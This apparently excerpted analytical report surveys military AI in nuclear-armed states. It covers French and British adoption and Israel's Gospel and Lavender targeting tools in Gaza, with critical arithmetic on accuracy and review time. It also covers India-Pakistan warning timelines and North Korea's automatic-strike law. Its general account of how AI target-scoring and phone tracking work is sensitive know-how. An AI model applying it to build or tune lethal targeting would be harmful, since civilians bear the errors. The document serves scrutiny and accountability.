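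One drawback is that French staffs will have to accept worse results or wait if Mistral's best model trails the best American one. Only the ministry can measure that gap properly, because the relevant test is how well each model handles the ministry's classified documents.

France's smaller scale is another disadvantage. The Pentagon requested more than ten times as much for supercomputers in a single year as France plans to spend on all its military AI by 2030. France has to pay for its own experts, data centre and secure network, and spread the cost over fewer users.

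France could also become dependent on Mistral, much as Britain has on Palantir. Rondepierre responds that AMIAD will turn to its own developers if companies cannot offer the right quality, price and timing. That threat works only as long as the agency keeps enough good people to carry it out.

In June 2026 the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest". *Intelligence artificielle : L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (Ministère des Armées, 2026) announced the designation, which allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law and should cut some delays from months to weeks. Britain and France have both used security grounds to avoid ordinary purchasing rules, though France also hopes to bring in new start-ups this way. The French ministry says it wants to "control the dependencies" it accepts,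 rather than become completely independent.

| System | Latest public evidence | Stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web (Britain) | Trials in Norway and in a May 2026 exercise | Test |
| Project ASGARD (Britain) | In use with the force in Estonia | Fielding |
| Palantir's platform (Britain) | Renewed contract for live operational decisions | Use in operations, scale unknown |
| GénIAl chatbot (France) | Delivered in 2024 | Fielding in offices |
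| Artemis.IA (France) | Cited as an example for command posts | Unclear |
| Mistral's models (France) | Three-year agreement from December 2025 | Contract |

### Silence about nuclear command

Britain's investment plan sets aside £63.6 billion over four years for submarines, warheads and the rest of its nuclear programme. The nuclear chapter does not mention AI, but this is weak evidence that Britain has no plans to use it in nuclear command. The chapter does not discuss nuclear command systems either, and the ministry says it has left some highly sensitive capabilities out of the document.

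France has said almost as little. Rondepierre told deputies that the ministry needed its own expertise "notably for AI relating to deterrence", a rare official reference to the subject. He gave no details, and the phrase could refer to warhead research, maintenance or submarine sonar as easily as command. The Mistral agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, which works on France's warheads but does plenty of civilian research too. Neither fact shows that France is putting AI into nuclear command. At most, France has stated an interest in AI for its nuclear forces in general.

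The best outside study, by Saltini for the European Leadership Network, covers the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The network commissioned surveys of British, French, Chinese and Russian writing, then brought together experts from all five countries in confidential workshops.

Saltini sorted what officials and independent experts had written about AI into five areas relevant to nuclear command. British officials saw uses in surveillance, decision support and targeting, while only independent experts discussed early warning and communications. French officials saw uses in all five. These statements mostly concern military AI in general, so they do not show that France was further ahead. Saltini found a "noticeable absence" of official French discussion of AI and nuclear weapons.

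The study gives two reasons for the French silence. French experts considered current AI too immature to take seriously in nuclear doctrine. The country's debate about deterrence is also conservative, and raising AI might look like a departure from a settled balance. France worried more about other nuclear states relying too heavily on AI than about its own use of it. Its armed forces also wanted to be able to operate without AI in extreme situations.

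Saltini found little or no official British discussion of AI in nuclear strategy beyond a commitment to human control, which Britain and France both repeated in their 2022 statement with the United States. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, so Saltini thinks AI could be useful for secure communications with submarines at sea, as well as for early warning and decision support. This inference from the kind of force Britain has is not evidence that the navy has such a project.

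The study was published in November 2023, before France created AMIAD and before Britain announced its targeting web. Both countries have since expanded AI in their conventional forces, which could indirectly influence nuclear decisions, as it could in the United States. Britain is building an operations centre for air, space and missile defence, with AI-enhanced command software connected to the targeting web. If that centre reported incoming missiles during a nuclear crisis, the report would matter to the prime minister, whatever software the submarines use.

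In the study's tabletop exercises, many experts preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis. They were more willing to accept AI advice that matched their existing beliefs, and younger participants tended to trust it more. They also wanted separate warning systems that did not all draw on the same AI data.

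## AI in Israeli, Indian, Pakistani and North Korean command systems

Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea are the four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel's use of AI is much better documented than that of the others, because intelligence officers have told journalists how two systems, the Gospel and Lavender, helped them pick targets in Gaza. India and Pakistan praised their command networks after they fought each other in May 2025, and North Korea has mostly shown off drones. Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional forces.

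### How the Gospel and Lavender find targets

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. According to the IDF (2024), the system combines data from separate databases and points analysts to objects more likely to have a military connection.

+972 Magazine's investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Its sources said that the Gospel recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that the file on each home gave the number of civilians likely to die.

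Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred that Lavender probably uses a method called positive unlabelled learning. It based this on a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, though the talk may have described a different tool with the same underlying technology. For example, analysts might start with a list of 1,000 people they believe to be militants. Everyone else in Gaza would be unlabelled, a mix of civilians and unidentified militants. The program would find traits that are more common among the 1,000 than among the rest, then give a high score to anyone else who has them.

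A 2021 book describes a similar "target machine". *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) identified the book's author, "Brigadier General Y.S.", as the commander of Unit 8200. The book lists possible signs of militancy, including belonging to a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. These signs can become unreliable in a war. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, so a new address was then very weak evidence of militancy.

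Errors in the list of known militants also affect how the model scores other people. Fortune (2024) reports that the training data included some civil defence workers. A model trained on this data would tend to give other rescue workers high scores too.

Officers reportedly choose the Lavender score above which they may mark a person for attack. Lowering this threshold gives them more names but usually also more mistakes. A commander can therefore get more targets without changing the software.

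A third tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people marked as targets and alerts operators when one enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. Phones don't reliably show where their owners are, because people in a war may swap or lose them. If 90% of the people Lavender marked were militants, and 80% of those marked still had their phones, an alert would have a 72% chance of locating a militant, assuming the two errors were unrelated.

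The military also used phone signals to estimate how many civilians remained in each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Officers told journalists that these estimates influenced which weapons they used. But Israel had cut the power lines, so a block full of people could look empty because their phone batteries had died.

### The figures from Gaza

Fortune reports that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers reportedly knew that it was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. If 90% accuracy means that 90% of the people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not.

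In an extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, ten analysts could review all 37,000 names in less than 21 hours each. The check would catch some women listed by mistake but no civilian men. The sources added that early in the war officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone.

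All these figures come from unnamed sources, and Fortune could not verify them. Still, the officers were describing their own work, and several gave similar accounts.

The evidence for the Gospel's speed is better, because some of it comes from named officials. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based targeting centre had generated 100 a day during the 2021 operation. +972 Magazine also collected figures for the number of targets the military actually struck:

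| Operation in Gaza | Length in days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| From October 2023 | First 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The Israeli military already had the Gospel in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. The large increase came only after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when Israel set out to destroy Hamas. Leaders first had to want that rate of bombing, but software made it easier to sustain. In earlier operations, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after ten days to three weeks.

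Even 100 new targets a day would have added up to only 3,500 in 35 days. The other 11,500 must have come from targets already on file, faster production than in 2021, or ordinary methods, so it would be wrong to call all 15,000 AI-generated.

No one can judge the systems' accuracy from the death toll, because officers can knowingly kill a militant's family along with him even when a program has identified him correctly. Gaza's Hamas-run authorities counted 14,800 dead by 23 November 2023, while the Israeli military estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 armed militants. One source said that a general order called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed strikes on every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. People set that limit, and it may have affected the death toll more than any error in Lavender.

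### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF calls it "completely false" that AI selects targets autonomously or that the military uses these tools to strike unlawfully. Its account, last updated in October 2026, says an analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion from the Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. It says a commander then decides whether to strike, after considering the law and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says no one may treat a person as a target merely for being in it.

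The IDF's denial that the system is autonomous only partly addresses the criticism, since +972 Magazine's sources also said that people approved the targets, but complained that the approval was hasty. Both accounts could be accurate if people ignored the rules, because the IDF describes what its rules require while the officers describe what they say happened.

The IDF says its procedures forbid strikes by category without an individual assessment, which is hard to reconcile with a general order like "Collateral Damage 5". It also says the tools cannot generate targets on their own, but in November 2023 its spokesperson said that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

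The IDF told The Washington Post, in a story that NZ Herald carried, that the tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. That is possible, since an analyst who can see five sources at once may notice that a suspected weapons store is now a clinic. But the IDF has published no error rates from before and after it introduced the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and adds that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems. Logs showing how long each analyst had each file open would settle much of this dispute.

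Both systems are used in operations, the last stage of the adoption ladder, but only for conventional targeting. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and there is no reliable public information about AI in its nuclear command.

### India's claims from May 2025

India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. Indian officials later partly credited AI and automation for India's performance.

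The best-known Indian system is Akashteer, an army network that combines data from air defence radars into one picture and helps assign guns and missiles to targets. The Indian government's press office said Akashteer had intercepted every incoming projectile. That was an exaggeration, because Indian officers had acknowledged on 10 May that several air bases had suffered limited damage. It is also unclear how much of Akashteer is machine learning. The US air defence system SAGE did the same kind of work in the 1950s with hand-written rules.

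Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who was in charge of the army's information systems during the fighting, said in October 2025 that AI tools had helped to combine intelligence and identify threats, and put their accuracy at 94%.

An accuracy figure like this means little without the number of threats and the types of error. If 50 of 1,000 radio signals come from enemy radars, a program that labels all 1,000 harmless is 95% accurate but misses every enemy radar signal. A useful report would include how many of the 50 the program found and how many harmless signals it flagged by mistake. No outside body is known to have checked the 94% figure or the claim about Akashteer. Both are evidence that India used these systems in operations, but not that the systems worked as well as officials said.

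### India's nuclear forces

In the February 2026 survey for SIPRI, Saalman found that India's known military AI is "not strongly nuclear-related", though some of it could have nuclear uses later. Official documents focus on borders, terrorism and conventional war. A 2022 report from the Department of Defence Production covers AI in command systems, intelligence, logistics and autonomous weapons but does not use the word "nuclear".

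The exceptions are mostly uses of AI in equipment, which do not help anyone decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. In February 2025 the director of a state-run Indian missile laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India's Rafale jets, which can carry nuclear weapons, have a French accelerator that processes aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The navy is thought to be adding AI to the system that monitors engines, power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels.

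A Political Council under the prime minister decides whether India uses nuclear weapons, according to a 2003 government statement that remains one of the few official descriptions of the country's nuclear command. An Executive Council under the national security adviser supplies information and carries out orders. As in the United States, AI would most likely influence a nuclear decision indirectly, in India's case through the information that reaches the Executive Council.

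India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, with an exception for biological or chemical attacks. It told a UN meeting in 2025 that human judgement over autonomous weapons was essential, but it has not endorsed the declarations from the summits on responsible military AI. Most Indian discussion of AI in nuclear command comes from academics and retired officers, who have called for human oversight and more openness.

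### Pakistan's air force and nuclear policy

Pakistan's air force founded a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, which shows institutional commitment but not what the centre's staff have built.

After the May 2025 fighting, Pakistan's air force said it had shot down several Indian jets by connecting fighters, ground radars, electronic warfare, cyber operations and space data in a single network. India's chief of defence staff later confirmed that India had lost aircraft, without saying how many. His statement partly supports the claim of success, but not a role for AI. A radar aircraft can send a target's position to a fighter over an ordinary data link, and the pilot can then fire without switching on the fighter's own radar. This improves command and needs no machine learning. The network has been used in operations, but any AI in it has no clear place on the ladder.

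Pakistan has gone further than India in its statements on nuclear command. Su, Wan and colleagues note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that Pakistan endorsed the declaration of the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, which calls for "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. France, Britain and the United States also endorsed it. The declaration is not binding and does not explain what involvement a person must have.

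There is no public evidence that Pakistan uses AI in nuclear command. It does have a strong reason to want faster warning.

### Seconds to judge a missile

During the fighting, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at several Pakistani air bases. One target was Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response. (They also describe the missile's guidance as AI-based, but for this they cite a Pakistani think tank.)

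The adviser had a political interest in making India's attack sound reckless, but geometry makes the figure plausible. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a missile flying 15 metres above flat ground only once it is about 34 kilometres away. A BrahMos flies at almost three times the speed of sound, or nearly a kilometre a second, so it would arrive about 36 seconds after the radar could first detect it. A radar aircraft could detect it much sooner if one were scanning in the right direction.

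Software can save some of those 36 seconds. If people need 20 seconds to confirm the track and pass it on, and a program needs two, commanders have 34 seconds left instead of 16. They still cannot do much in that time. The radar shows the missile's speed, height and direction, but not whether its warhead is nuclear. A program could only estimate the chance of that from other information, such as whether the two countries are already at war and whether India has moved its nuclear forces, and it would have almost no real cases to learn from.

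Ballistic missiles fly higher, so radars can detect them earlier, but between neighbours they may still arrive within minutes. An intercontinental missile's half-hour flight leaves time to check a satellite warning against radar. If a missile takes six minutes to arrive and the second sensor detects it after four, leaders have two minutes to confer. A planner under that pressure may decide to act on the first sensor alone, and a mistake that a few more minutes would have exposed could then start a nuclear war.

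In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile into Pakistan. According to Pakistan's military, it flew through the country's airspace for 3 minutes and 44 seconds before it crashed. India publicly admitted the accident two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because the countries were not in a crisis and a single missile is an unlikely way to start a war. If the same launch had happened during the May 2025 crisis, a program that took the crisis into account might reasonably have rated it as more dangerous.

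Faster warning is most tempting to a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike. Such a state can also protect itself by hiding its missiles, moving them or building more, which lets it wait to respond until it knows what has happened. Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads each, partly in response to India's missile defences.

India may also be moving towards a faster response. Some analysts argue that it is building the ability to launch on warning, before an enemy's missiles land. They point to Agni missiles that can be stored in sealed canisters with their warheads already attached. India has also reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range early-warning radars. Su and colleagues find no direct link between AI and these efforts. But if both countries planned to fire within minutes, each would have to trust the other's warning software as well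 as its own.

### North Korea

The evidence on North Korea consists of scientific papers, speeches and staged weapons tests. Hyuk Kim, who surveyed North Korean AI papers for the website 38 North in January 2024, found research applying machine learning to wargames and nuclear reactor safety. In the wargame research, a program learned tactics through reinforcement learning in a simulated battle. Software like this could eventually help military staff compare plans, but a published paper shows only that researchers were working on it.

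In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with AI and wanted unmanned systems and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces. He repeated the call at another drone test that September. The photographs showed drones hitting vehicles, but a drone can do that with a remote pilot or fixed coordinates. Even if the drones did recognise their own targets, that would be little evidence of AI in command, since a drone's vision software can work while headquarters still uses telephones and paper maps.

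North Korea has stated a general interest in military AI, done research on wargames and claimed to have tested AI drones. There is no reliable public evidence that it uses AI in its conventional or nuclear command systems, though such a secretive state could easily hide it.

A North Korean law from September 2022 is more worrying than any of the drones. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system over the country's nuclear forces. This sounds like Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death. "Automatically" could mean that a computer decides, but it could just as well mean that officers have standing orders to fire if Kim Jong Un is killed. The law does not specify who or what would judge that the command system was in danger, or how they would distinguish an attack from a communications failure.
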